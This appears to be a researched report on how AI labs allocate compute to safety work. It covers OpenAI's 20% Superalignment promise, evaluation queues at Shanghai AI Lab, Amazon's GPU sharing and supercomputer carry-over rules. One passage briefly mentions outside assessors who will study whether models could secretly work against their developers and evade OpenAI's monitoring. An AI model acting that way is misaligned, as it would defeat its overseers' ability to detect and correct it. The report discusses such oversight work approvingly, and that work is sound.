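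The two reports also use different denominators. Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with the July 2023 stock, whereas the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, presumably including chips that arrived later. For a fleet that does 100 to 200 units of work a year, 1% to 2% is 1 to 4 units, which is below 5 and far below 20. Even if the fleet had quadrupled while the team existed, 2% would have been only 8 units. The two reports' shares are therefore compatible, and they rule out the reading in which the team gets 20% of the 2023 stock every year.

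The percentages don't rule out that OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute near the end of the four years. That period runs until July 2027, and OpenAI could still say it will deliver the rest by then. thezvi considers the promise broken, and an exchange described in the New Yorker supports that view more strongly than the percentages do. When Leike complained to Murati about the lack of compute, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected OpenAI to deliver the chips in 2026 or 2027, she would more naturally have asked him to wait.

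The team may have had less computing power than its percentage suggests. A member told the New Yorker that most of its compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Old GPUs do less work per hour than newer ones, so a share measured in chip-hours would overstate what the team could do. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

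### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Altman and Brockman did not mention the 20% in their May 2024 reply to Leike, at least in the passages that Kahn and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quote. They promised rigorous testing and gave more weight to models under development than to theoretical ways of making later ones safe. They said it was acceptable if OpenAI's safety bar "pushes out release timelines", but gave no rule for when the company would postpone a launch.

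That summer, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% commitment. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking or, if it did not plan to honour the commitment, what percentage it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment, which he wrote "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. He described no steps for reaching 20%. He also gave no percentage, which the senators had requested only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the commitment.

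Kwon was right that the announcement hadn't reserved all the compute for one team. OpenAI had called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. The team's small share doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because other teams may have used compute for the same purpose.

But Kwon also broadened the purpose. In 2023, OpenAI dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment, which it said would add to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. Kwon wrote of AI safety in general, so OpenAI can count the tests and safeguards its products need anyway, and perhaps reach 20% without giving anyone more chips. He also replaced the four years with "a multi-year period", so the promise no longer has a clear end date.

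Altman's version was even broader. In a post on 1 August 2024, reproduced by NDTV, he promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company, without mentioning that this meant the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI meant his words literally, it had committed a fifth of a rapidly growing fleet to safety. Kwon's letter, from the same week, still tied the 20% to compute that OpenAI "had secured", but BNN Bloomberg's (2024) summary of the letter left out that limit.

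A different 20% figure has since added to the confusion. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, it said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This overhead comes from watching its AI systems while they work. OpenAI did not present it as fulfilling the old promise, but it could count towards that promise under Kwon's description. If OpenAI monitored all its computing, 100 units of other work would need 20 units of monitoring. Monitoring would then take up a sixth of the total, or about 17%, which would bring the company most of the way to 20% without any research on superintelligence.

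### Making a promise that binds

Managers at a budget meeting have to weigh specific, immediate requests against a long-term promise. A product team might need 5,000 chips by Monday, while a safety team has been promised 20% of compute over four years. The managers can refuse the safety team every quarter and still sincerely intend to make up for it later.

To prevent this, a lab would first have to specify what the 20% is a percentage of. It could promise 20% of the chip-hours its whole fleet delivers each quarter, so that the amount grows with the fleet, or it could instead promise a fixed number of H100-hours. Either way, the team could calculate how much compute it was owed. Counting in H100 equivalents would also stop a lab from meeting its target with its oldest chips.

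The schedule has to set an amount for each quarter, because managers allocate compute quarterly. Four years contain 16 quarterly budgets, and OpenAI didn't publish an amount for any of them. For the invented fleet, 20 units spread evenly would be 1.25 units per quarter. A team that received only 0.5 units in the first quarter could show the shortfall at the next budget meeting, after three months instead of four years. The lab would also need a carry-over rule that added the missing 0.75 units to the team's allocation for the next quarter. None of the accounts of OpenAI's process mentions whether unused or undelivered compute carries over.

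Someone also has to be responsible for claiming the promised compute. After OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its members elsewhere, no single team could ask for the rest of the 20%. In 2026, OpenAI merged its safety work into research, and Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left. The Next Web reported that Chen wrote to employees that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If so, testers may learn of a launch date early enough to influence it. But Chen, who divides the research compute, now also seems to be responsible for safety's share of it. Someone outside his chain of command could object when a large training run takes the safety team's chips, provided they can appeal to someone above Chen.

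The last requirement is a way for outsiders to check the share of compute used for safety. OpenAI knows which jobs run on its chips, so it could publish the total for safety every quarter, with a list of the kinds of work it counted. Without that list, two honest accountants could calculate very different shares, depending on whether they included routine product safeguards.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse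 models during training. The assessors may see unfinished models, source code and training data, and talk to the staff responsible. Their tasks don't include measuring how much compute safety receives, and OpenAI's examples of what they may see don't include its compute budgets or the records of which team used which chips.

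## Reserved chips and waiting evaluations at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a Chinese research institute that develops the InternLM language models. Unlike OpenAI, it has published records of which jobs used the chips in two of its clusters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analysed the records from March to August 2023 and found that evaluations were the smallest and shortest jobs, yet waited longest for chips.

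The two clusters, Seren and Kalos, belong to a data centre called Acme. Seren had 2,288 Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100) and Kalos had 2,416, with eight in each server. The lab used them to develop models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It served finished models from a separate cluster, so evaluations at Acme competed for chips with training and experiments but not with customers' requests.

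### Why the smallest jobs waited longest

Acme's scheduler set chips aside for large pretraining jobs. The paper calls this quota reservation, and a quota here guarantees a number of chips as well as capping it. Other jobs ran on a best-effort basis, starting only when chips were spare. Pretraining jobs often needed more than 100 chips, while evaluations typically needed fewer than four.

| Kalos | Share of jobs | Share of chip time |
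|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Everything else | 3.9% | 5.2% |

By these figures, the average pretraining job used about 3,400 times as much chip time as the average evaluation. The split on Seren was similar but less extreme, with pretraining making up 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of chip time. Most jobs there were again evaluations.

Earlier studies of clusters at Microsoft, SenseTime and Alibaba had found that larger jobs wait longer, as expected if a large job needs many chips to be free before it can start. At Acme, chips were already reserved for large jobs. An evaluation needed only one or two chips, but they had to come from the small unreserved part of the cluster, where evaluations also had low priority.

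Developers also submitted evaluations in large batches. They tested each version of a model saved during pretraining on about 60 sets of questions or tasks, usually submitting all the tests at once. Some tests would therefore have waited for others even without pretraining on the cluster. Hu and colleagues mention both causes but don't estimate how much each contributed.

In a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips, managers reserve 960 for pretraining, but the current run uses only 900 of them. Other jobs occupy 30 of the 40 unreserved chips. Developers then submit 60 tests that each need one chip for four minutes. The 10 free chips run them in six rounds, so tests wait an average of 10 minutes to start, and the last results arrive after 24 minutes. The 60 idle reserved chips could run every test at once.

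A scheduler can avoid this by lending reserved chips to short jobs, like the one in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*. When that scheduler ran without its predictions of job length, both waiting and idle time increased. Acme's evaluations would have been well suited to borrowing chips, because developers knew roughly how long each test set took. The lab's best-effort rule may have allowed some lending, but the paper on Acme says only that evaluations used "the limited spare resources".

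### How long the evaluations waited

The paper plots waiting times as curves, but its text doesn't give a typical wait in minutes or hours. Shanghai AI Lab's public job records, *AcmeTrace*, list each job's wait in seconds, so anyone can calculate the average for evaluations. The four sample jobs in the description of the records waited between 10 and 32 seconds, but the lab classified them all as "Other", not as evaluations.

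The recalculated average might not match the paper's chart. The paper reports about 684,000 jobs that used GPUs, while the public records contain 470,497. Both include about 410,000 jobs without GPUs, so the missing records are all for GPU jobs, which are the relevant ones here.

The text therefore shows that evaluations waited longest, but not whether they waited minutes or hours. Half of all GPU jobs at Acme ran for two minutes or less, so a ten-minute wait would be long compared with a typical job. It would hardly affect a launch date, though, unless developers needed each result to design the next test. Thirty tests in a row, each with a two-hour wait, would add two and a half days.

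At Acme, late evaluation results mainly affected the training run, because developers evaluated saved versions to follow the model's progress and adjust the training. Hu and colleagues profiled a 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips. If something is wrong with a run of that size, each hour of delay in the results wastes 2,048 chip-hours. A four-minute test on one chip uses less than a tenth of a chip-hour. Reserving almost all the chips for pretraining can therefore waste some pretraining time by delaying the tests that could reveal a problem.

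The lab could also have let evaluations interrupt pretraining, but a large run that stops has to resume from its last saved version, and restarting takes time. Hu and colleagues consider the lost work and time too great for language models. The lab's runs were already interrupted often. Jobs that failed because of faults in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, used 800 GPUs on average and had typically run for several hours. Developers took turns on call to restart failed runs, sometimes at night.

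The lab later found a way to save models while training continued, which made saving 3.6 to 58.7 times faster. When saves are more frequent, less work is lost if training is interrupted. Even so, it would rarely make sense to stop 2,048 chips for a test that needs one, and using a few chips outside the training run would work better.

### Where the time went in one evaluation

Evaluations also left reserved chips idle. The researchers timed a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The chip was idle for the last 42 seconds, or 19.0% of the test, while ordinary processors (CPUs) ran the model's programs to see whether they worked. The other times in the table are calculated from these two numbers.

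| Stage | Share of the time | Seconds | Use of the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the model and preparing the problems | 29.5% | 65 | Little or none |
| Writing the programs | 51.5% | 114 | Running the model |
| Checking the programs | 19.0% | 42 | None |

The GPU did useful work for only about half of the 221 seconds. Some other tests left the GPU idle for longer, because scoring could take up to 30 minutes. These included tests that sent the model's conversations to GPT-4 and held the GPU until the grades came back. The scheduler still counted the idle GPU as taken, so the next evaluation in the queue had to wait for it.

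### The repair

The lab built a program called a trial coordinator, which sits between the scheduler and the evaluation software. It changes three things.

The coordinator loads the model once per server. Previously, every test fetched its own copy from remote storage, and eight tests on one server shared a 25-gigabit-per-second link. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so one copy would take at least 4.5 seconds on that link, and eight copies at least 36. The coordinator now first starts a small job that copies the model into the server's main memory. Each test then loads it from there over a much faster internal connection, and the coordinator deletes the copy when the tests are finished.

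The coordinator also moves scoring off the GPU. As soon as the model has produced its answers, the test saves them to a file and releases the chip. A separate CPU job then scores them. Acme had plenty of CPU capacity for this, with 16 CPUs for every GPU and most of them lightly used.

With loading and scoring handled separately, the coordinator can spread the test sets more evenly. Based on their known running times, it combines short test sets into one job, so the model loads only once, and splits long ones across chips. Tests with slow scoring go first, so the CPUs can score them while the GPUs run the rest.

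Hu and colleagues tried the coordinator on 63 test sets with a 7-billion-parameter model. It completed them 1.3 times as fast on one server and 1.8 times as fast on four, reducing the time by 23% and 44%. Removing all the idle time from the HumanEval test would make it 1.94 times as fast, so if HumanEval is typical, 1.8 is close to the most that removing idle time can achieve. Any gain beyond that would have to come from faster work on the GPU or a better division of the tests.

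The gain was smaller on the single server, where chips were scarcest. This is probably because, with 32 chips for 63 test sets, one long set can delay the results while most of the chips sit idle, so splitting it helps a lot. With eight chips, there is usually another test to run. The difference matters because evaluations at Acme normally had few chips.

The experiment measured how long the tests took on a given number of servers. It didn't measure the wait for those servers. The coordinator doesn't raise the priority of evaluations, but it may still shorten the queue because each test frees its chip sooner.

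A similar improvement could have helped the invented lab whose training run ended 15 days late. Its testers had 100 chips for 15 days to run tests that needed 48,000 chip-hours. If the tests ran 1.3 times as fast, they would take 15.4 days and just miss the launch. At 1.8 times, they would take 11.1 days and finish in time, without extra chips or a later launch.

### What another 1% of the chips would do

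Reserving a further 1% of Kalos for evaluations would have taken 24 chips, or three servers. The study doesn't propose this, and the following figures are calculated from its numbers.

Evaluations took 0.8% of the chip time that jobs used on Kalos, which is equivalent to at most 19 chips running day and night. The new reservation of 24 chips could therefore cover the evaluations' average use on its own, with about five chips to spare.

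Averages hide the batches, however. The next table returns to the hypothetical batch of 60 tests that each need one chip for four minutes.

| Chips free for the batch | Average wait | Last result after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 24 | 3.2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 60 | None | 4 minutes |

Larger models need more chips per test. At two bytes per parameter, a 123-billion-parameter model takes up 246 gigabytes and needs at least four of Acme's 80-gigabyte chips. The 24 chips could then run only six tests at a time, so the batch would take ten rounds instead of three, and each round would probably last longer.

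Reserving the chips would slow pretraining only slightly. If all 24 chips came out of pretraining's share, that share would fall from 94% to 93% of the chip time. A 60-day run would take about 15 hours longer, assuming that its speed fell in proportion. A run on 2,048 chips might not slow down at all, because it leaves 368 of Kalos's chips free. But a large run may need a particular group of neighbouring servers, so it also matters which three servers the evaluators get.

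Managers would have to accept some reserved chips being idle between batches. If all the evaluations moved to the reserved servers, about a fifth of the 24 chips would be idle on average, or 0.2% of the cluster. If the evaluations also kept using spare chips, the reserved chips would be idle more often.

### From quality tests to safety tests

Most of the tests the study describes measured quality, such as whether a model could write a working program or hold a good conversation. Hu and colleagues mention toxicity and fairness among the things developers should check, but they don't describe tests for dangerous abilities. Their results therefore don't show that a safety evaluation waited for chips, or that the lab released a model before finishing its safety tests.

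The scheduler's rules would affect a safety test in the same way if the lab gave it the same low priority. But the lab has more reason to prioritize a test of a finished model, because a release may depend on it. Managers could put that test at the front of the queue and leave routine ones at the back. The repair might also help less with safety tests. A long test in which a model tries to break into a computer system spends a smaller part of its time on loading, and the coordinator can't split it if each step depends on the one before.

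The data are also three years old, from when the models being tested were much simpler than today's, and they come from a research institute that served its customers on other machines. At a commercial lab, customer demand could leave evaluators with even fewer spare chips during the day, and perhaps more at night.

### Newer clusters

More recent studies confirm that small jobs use little chip time, but they disagree about which jobs wait. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s that a single project used to adapt two large language models for medical work. Single-server jobs, which included evaluations, made up 76.9% of all jobs but took 1.8% of the chip time. The median single-server job used its GPUs at 23.4%, compared with 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers, which supports the Acme study's finding that evaluations leave chips idle.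 None of the project's seven observations concerns waiting times, and no other team was competing for the chips.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) examines ten days of records from a cluster where, unlike at Acme, larger jobs waited longer. The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs. Small jobs waited longest at Acme because large jobs had reserved chips, and without such reservations large jobs would probably wait longer. In the 2026 records, even single-GPU jobs waited while the cluster's GPUs were running at 29% of their capacity, so a long queue is poor evidence that a lab has no computing power left for tests.

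*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the new studies, gives the strongest reason not to treat Acme as typical. It analyses six months of 2025 records from an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 chips, used by 81 departments. The study groups model evaluation with other batch work that runs finished models, such as generating data. In this group, 98.6% of jobs had low priority, which made them cheaper but allowed high-priority jobs to preempt them. Yet the median wait for all tasks on the cluster was one second.

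Some evaluations may have waited longer than a few seconds. Li and colleagues report that 90% of high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds, but evaluations were rarely high-priority. The cluster also has quotas, and a team that has used up its quota may hold back its next test. The scheduler's records would not include the time the team waits before submitting it. The cluster excludes pretraining of the largest models, which typically runs on dedicated machines, so it lacks the large reservations that kept Acme's evaluations waiting.

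Low-priority jobs at Alibaba run on chips that departments reserve for busy hours and can release temporarily when they don't need them. This idle capacity peaks around midnight, and low-priority jobs raise the share of chips in use from 68% to 93%. An evaluation can start quickly on such a chip and then lose it in the morning, so a short wait doesn't guarantee an early result. Alibaba's scheduler is designed to limit the work lost when a job is preempted, which helps most with tests that can't save their progress.

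Newer schedulers still favour jobs with guaranteed chips. *DeepShare* (2026) describes one that considers guaranteed jobs before best-effort jobs and never preempts a guaranteed job. Within each class, it first serves the team that has received the least relative to its quota, then gives priority to jobs predicted to be short. These rules would favour an evaluation team with a guaranteed quota of 24 chips, because its tests are short and a training run could not preempt them. If the team submitted the same tests as best-effort jobs, the tests would wait behind every guaranteed job, no matter how short the tests were.

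## Unused compute at Amazon, in cloud reservations and at public supercomputers

An evaluation team with 24 guaranteed chips and nothing to test for a day leaves 576 chip-hours unused, and they can't be saved for later. If a carry-over rule lets the team make up the lost day the following week, it will need 48 chips for a day instead of 24, and the extra 24 will have to come from other teams that expect to use them.

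The German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) explains in *Can I get my compute time back?* why it can't replace the time a project loses when a server breaks down during a job. Its supercomputer delivers a fixed number of node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server in use for an hour). The centre estimates that number, allowing for downtime and for gaps that the scheduler can't fill, and a scientific committee gives all of it to research projects. No node-hours are left to replace the lost ones, even though the project did nothing wrong.

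### Recall at Amazon

Amazon's retail business gets its GPUs from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. In early 2024, some retail employees waited months for GPUs, which delayed launches in e-commerce and logistics. Amazon responded in July with Project Greenland, a central system for sharing GPUs among teams, according to a Data Center Dynamics summary of a Business Insider report based on internal Amazon documents.

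A team that wants GPUs must show that its project is approved and ready to start, and say when it expects the benefits. Amazon ranks the requests on several factors, including the financial benefit per GPU and how complete the team's data are. The retail business had more than 160 AI projects, and under one guideline GPUs were "too valuable to be given out on a first-come, first-served basis". Amazon can recall chips from an approved project if another has more promise. By 2025, all requests had to go through Greenland, which also tracks how much each project uses its chips and lends idle servers to other teams.

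A job advertisement for Amazon's Greenland team, *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland*, mentions "15-30% idle capacity across GPU allocation". It attributes this to giving each team its own chips, which then stand idle in quiet seasons, during holidays or when a job finishes early. The advertisement doesn't define "idle" or specify which chips the team measured, and a team hiring people to reduce waste has a reason to make the waste sound large.

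Sharing these chips may not have been enough to end the shortage. In the second half of 2024, the retail business lacked more than 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, or over 8,000 chips. To cover that with idle chips, it would have needed a fleet of about 27,000 if 30% were idle, or about 53,000 if 15% were. The size of the fleet isn't public, and a chip that is idle in February doesn't help a team that needs it in November. Amazon told Business Insider that the estimates in the documents were out of date and that it now had ample GPU capacity.

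Ranking requests by financial benefit could leave less compute for testing. Suppose a team wants 400 GPUs for a shopping assistant that should earn $8 million a year, or $20,000 per GPU, and needs another 80 GPUs to test it for harmful advice. If the team requests the test GPUs separately, that request ranks last because testing earns nothing. If it includes them in the assistant's request, the benefit falls to about $16,700 per GPU, so the team has a reason to ask for fewer of them. Amazon's guidelines also allow for "common sense considerations", which might prevent this, but the published accounts don't explain how Amazon ranks tests.

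By 2026, AWS was asking its own engineers to use less compute, according to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *New Trend in Agentic AI* (2026) relays that executives told engineers this at a meeting in May, and that engineers' waits for CPUs had grown from hours to days. AWS wanted to keep enough capacity for EC2, its server rental service. Newsquawk's *AWS (AMZN) reportedly told internal engineering teams to reduce CPU and AI*, a summary of the same report, mentions AI chips as well as CPUs. The evidence for a limit on AI chips is weak, because The Information's headline mentions only CPUs and its sources are unnamed.

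A shortage of CPUs can still hold up an evaluation. Shanghai AI Laboratory shortened its tests by moving the scoring to its plentiful CPUs, but AWS engineers who wait days for a CPU couldn't rely on this method. AI agents carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, so testing them also requires CPUs to run that computer. Wallstreetcn blames the shortage on the spread of such agents, citing Intel data that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in use has risen from 1:4 to nearly 1:1. A team that has its GPUs but is still waiting for CPUs will appear to be wasting the GPUs, and under a system like Greenland's it could lose them.

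### Renting chips for fixed dates

A team can also rent chips from a cloud company for a fixed period. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which start and end on set dates. The customer pays the whole price in advance and can't cancel. Shortly before the block ends, AWS shuts down any machines still running, unless it has the capacity to extend the block and the customer pays for the extra days. Google's calendar reservations also have fixed start and end dates. Once Google approves a reservation, the customer can't cancel it and pays for the whole period, whether or not it uses the chips.

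When a customer reserves cloud chips for fixed dates, unused hours lapse and the customer still pays for them. Suppose an evaluation team rents 200 chips for 14 days from 1 April at $2 per chip-hour, which costs $134,400. If the model arrives a week late, on 8 April, the team loses 33,600 chip-hours, for which it paid $67,200. If the tests need the full two weeks, the team also has to find another block that starts on 15 April. Booking a later block would avoid this, but a model that arrived on time would then have to wait for the chips.

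A rented block protects the team from other customers who want the same chips, but the team's own managers may still decide on 3 April to give the 200 chips to an overdue training run until the model arrives.

### What supercomputing centres do with unused time

Public supercomputers serve hundreds of research groups, so the centres that run them publish their allocation rules. Some centres cancel compute time that a project hasn't used. The Laboratory Computing Resource Center at Argonne National Laboratory does this every quarter, and its *Allocation Expiration Policy* rules out any carry-over. At the German Climate Computing Centre, compute time also expires after three months, according to the centre's *Resource allocation*.

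Australia's National Computational Infrastructure (NCI) gives some of its time to universities, which divide it among their researchers. At the University of Sydney, researchers forfeit any time they haven't used by the end of the quarter, and Sydney Informatics Hub, the university's research computing group, warns that unused time counts against them when they next apply to the national scheme. A project that expects to need less can hand time back early in the quarter for another project to use. The university's *Sydney Scheme* also lets it reclaim unused time before the quarter ends. At Monash University, Monash eResearch initially gives large projects only half of their grant. It may cut a project's time mid-term if the project has used less than 75%.

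NERSC, a computing centre of the US Department of Energy in Berkeley, takes back time in stages. Each project forecasts how much of its yearly allocation it will use in each quarter. In 2024, if actual use *U* fell short of the forecast *E*, the centre removed half the difference:

time removed = 0.5 × (*E* − *U*)

NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* illustrates the formula with an allocation of 1,000 node-hours and a forecast of equal use in every quarter.

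| Date in 2024 | Forecast use so far | Actual use so far | Time removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| 17 July | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| 16 October | 750 | 150 | 300 |

If these figures describe a single project and the cuts are cumulative, the project loses 600 node-hours. Having used 150, it has 250 left, the amount it had planned to use in the fourth quarter. A project that was slow for nine months can still work at its planned speed for the last three, but it can't catch up.

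The forecast matters more than the formula for a team that expects to do its work all at once. An evaluation team waiting for a model in October could forecast no use until then and lose none of its allocation by waiting. If many projects choose the same quarter, NERSC discusses this with them early in the year. But a team that forecasts a model in March but receives it in May would lose compute time in April. In 2024, such a team could ask for an exemption from the April cut but not from later ones. Under the newer rules in NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, a project that has lost compute time can ask the Department of Energy for more.

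Unused time lapses at the end of the year. NERSC reported that unused time from 2023 didn't carry over into 2024, except for projects in a programme called ALCC. Those projects could use their time until 30 June 2024 because ALCC awards run from July to June.

INCITE, another Department of Energy programme, gives out up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, two of the largest US supercomputers. Under its rules for 2026, it keeps no time in reserve (INCITE, 2024). A project that has used up its award can keep submitting jobs, but at a lower priority. The centres may also give time from a barely used award to another team, after talking to the researcher in charge. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* limits these cuts at Argonne's leadership computing facility, which houses Aurora.

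| Date | Share of the award used | Most that the centre takes from the unused time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 10% to 15% | 15% |
| 1 May | Under 10% | 30% |
| 1 September | 33% to 50% | 33% |
| 1 September | 10% to 33% | 50% |
| 1 September | Under 10% | 75% |

A project with a million node-hours that has used 8% by 1 May could lose up to 276,000 of them. The centre decides case by case, so a project with a good reason for its delay may keep them all. It can't keep them beyond the end of its award, because INCITE's *proposal renewal instructions* rule out extensions. ALCC projects face similar cuts in November 2026 and March 2027. According to ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information*, the research leaders get a reminder two weeks before a cut and have a week to ask for an exemption.

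The Zuse Institute in Berlin is more generous. Under the rules in NHR@ZIB's *Compute Project*, a project's unused time carries over automatically into the next quarter, but only once. A project that receives 100,000 core-hours (hours of use of one processor core) each quarter can therefore start a quarter with at most 200,000. A project that runs out early can borrow from its later quarters, and one that has used its whole allocation can make an emergency request for up to 10% of the original amount. If a project is ending, it can ask for a fifth quarter to use time left over from the fourth.

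RWTH Aachen University allocates computing time by month instead of by quarter for projects in its research alliance with the Jülich research centre. It carries up to one month's unused time into the next month but no further, so that projects can't save it up for later. A newer university page describes a limit on a project's total use over any three months. A project with 2,000 core-hours a month may use 2,500, then 1,500, then 2,000. If it uses 3,000 every month, it exceeds the three-month limit of 6,000, and its jobs continue at a lower priority.

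### An invented example: a run that starts too late

A team at a hypothetical lab has 1,000 chips for a 90-day quarter and wants to train a model for 60 days. Before training starts, the team checks the training data for instructions on making weapons. The check takes staff time but hardly any chips, and it lasts until day 40. The remaining 50 days allow 50,000 chip-days of training instead of the planned 60,000, so the run is one sixth short.

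The team's allocation for the quarter was 90,000 chip-days, so it had more than enough compute. But 40,000 of them passed while it waited for the check. It has three obvious ways out:

| Choice | Training completed | Data checked before training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check and start by day 30 | 60,000 chip-days | No | The team may train on dangerous data |
| Shrink the run | 50,000 chip-days | Yes | The model gets less training |
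| Carry over 10,000 chip-days | 60,000 chip-days | Yes | Another team may wait 10 days for 1,000 chips |

Under a lapse rule, the team can choose only between the first two. Let *p* be the probability that the data contain a flaw that would make the model unusable. Skipping the check gives an expected (1 − *p*) × 60,000 chip-days of useful training, and shrinking the run gives 50,000. A team that cares only about the amount of useful training would skip the check whenever *p* is below one sixth. In practice the threshold is probably lower, since the last sixth of a run usually improves a model less than the first sixth.

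This calculation counts only the chip time wasted on bad data, which is the full loss only if somebody later notices the problem and throws the model away. If nobody does, the lab may release a model that can help people make weapons, and most of the harm from skipping the check can't be measured in chip-days.

For this check, the team would do better to start training on day 30 while the check continues. If the data are clean, the run finishes on day 90. If they aren't, the team stops on day 40, discards what it has trained and starts again with clean data. It then has 50 days left, the same as if it had waited. The team loses nothing by starting early, because the discarded 10,000 chip-days would have lapsed anyway, though the lab may lose out if other teams could have borrowed the chips. This doesn't work for every check. For example, if the team needs to know whether it can safely contain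 the model, it should wait for the answer before it starts training.

The published rules would treat the team quite differently. The next table shows the case where the team had planned to use its whole allocation, starts training on day 41, and continues its project into the next quarter. It leaves out any new allocation for that quarter.

| Rule | Chip-days left on day 91 | Enough for the missing 10,000? |
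|---|---|---|
| LCRC: everything lapses | 0 | No |
| NERSC in 2024: half the shortfall lapses | 20,000 | Yes |
| NHR@ZIB: unused time carries over once | 40,000 | Yes |

Amazon's system might be worse for the team than a strict lapse rule. A manager who sees 1,000 chips idle for five weeks has good reason to recall them, and then the team can't start on day 41 either. The team would do better to lend the chips out and agree on a return date.

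An allocation of 10,000 chip-days doesn't guarantee that the chips will be available when a run needs them. It could mean 1,000 chips for 10 days or about 111 chips for 90 days, and a large run can't do much with 111. If the team keeps its 1,000 chips for the next quarter, it can let the run continue for 10 more days and do a little less afterwards. If another team is due to take over the chips on day 91, the extension delays that team's start to day 101. Unless that team has time to spare, it will face the same choice between a shorter run and a skipped check.

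Managers could spread the loss more widely. In a lab with 10,000 chips, the other teams together hold 9,000, and each could give up a ninth of its chips for 10 days. A team with many small experiments would hardly notice, but a large run that needs all its chips would have to stop.

### Whether deadlines make people rush

The hypothetical team rushes only if it prefers to skip the check, and real teams might not. The best evidence on how people behave when a budget is about to expire comes from government spending. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) examined purchases by US federal agencies, most of which lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for about 9% of the year's total, compared with 2% if agencies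 had spread their spending evenly.

They also found that information technology (IT) projects that agencies bought at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. This might happen even without a deadline, if officials deal with their best projects first and leave the doubtful ones until last. However, the Department of Justice could roll unused money over to pay for later IT projects, and its IT spending rose much less at the end of the year than that of other agencies. A single department may differ from the rest in other ways, but the comparison supports the view that the deadline causes at least part of the rush.

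An agency can spend five times as much in the last week of September as in an ordinary week, but a cluster that is already busy can't do five times as much work. If everyone rushes, most jobs wait in the queue, and some users' time expires before their jobs can start. On a cluster with idle chips, a hasty experiment of little value costs the lab little more than the electricity. Rushing a large training run, as in the example above, is the main danger because the lab may use the resulting model for years.

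Figures from NERSC are consistent with a late rush but don't prove one. Towards the end of the first quarter of 2024, NERSC (2024) told its users that more than half of all projects had used less than 8% of their allocated time, and that more than a fifth had used none. A project that uses 8% in the first quarter has to use nearly 31% in each remaining quarter to use its full allocation, almost four times as much.

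The centre also counted how many projects would use at least 90% of their GPU time.

| Date in 2024 | On pace to use 90% by the end of the year | Had already used 90% | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 27.0% | 7.3% | 65.7% |
| 1 July | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% |
| 1 October | 39.7% | 23.9% | 36.4% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. The share of projects that were behind fell by almost half in six months, so many of them sped up. NERSC takes back time partly to shorten queues later in the year, which suggests that it expects a rush. But its figures end on 1 October, more than three months before the allocation year did, and they don't measure the quality of the work. NERSC was also cutting allocations during 2024, so some projects may have sped up because of the cuts, long before their remaining time was due to lapse.

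A research project can have a reason to use up its computing time even when it no longer needs that time. The German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) tells researchers that reviewers like to see a project that used more than its share, and that getting a large allocation is "much harder" after leaving time unused. It advises them to keep at least one job in the queue at all times. Researchers at the University of Sydney face the same pressure because unused time counts against them later.

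This can punish a team for becoming more efficient. In an email archived by Jefferson Lab (2025), a member of a physics group that processes its data at NERSC told colleagues in December 2025 that the group had received 50,000 node-hours for 2026, far fewer than it had requested. The group had improved the way it ran its jobs at the start of 2025, and then used only 86,000 of its 200,000 node-hours that year. The member assumed that the low use was partly to blame for the smaller award. NERSC may have had other reasons, and the group expected the new award to be nearly enough for its next set of data.

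An evaluation team at an AI lab could face the same problem if it made its tests faster, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did. If managers base next quarter's allocation on past use, the team will lose the chips it freed, which it could have used for more thorough tests.

### The case for letting compute lapse

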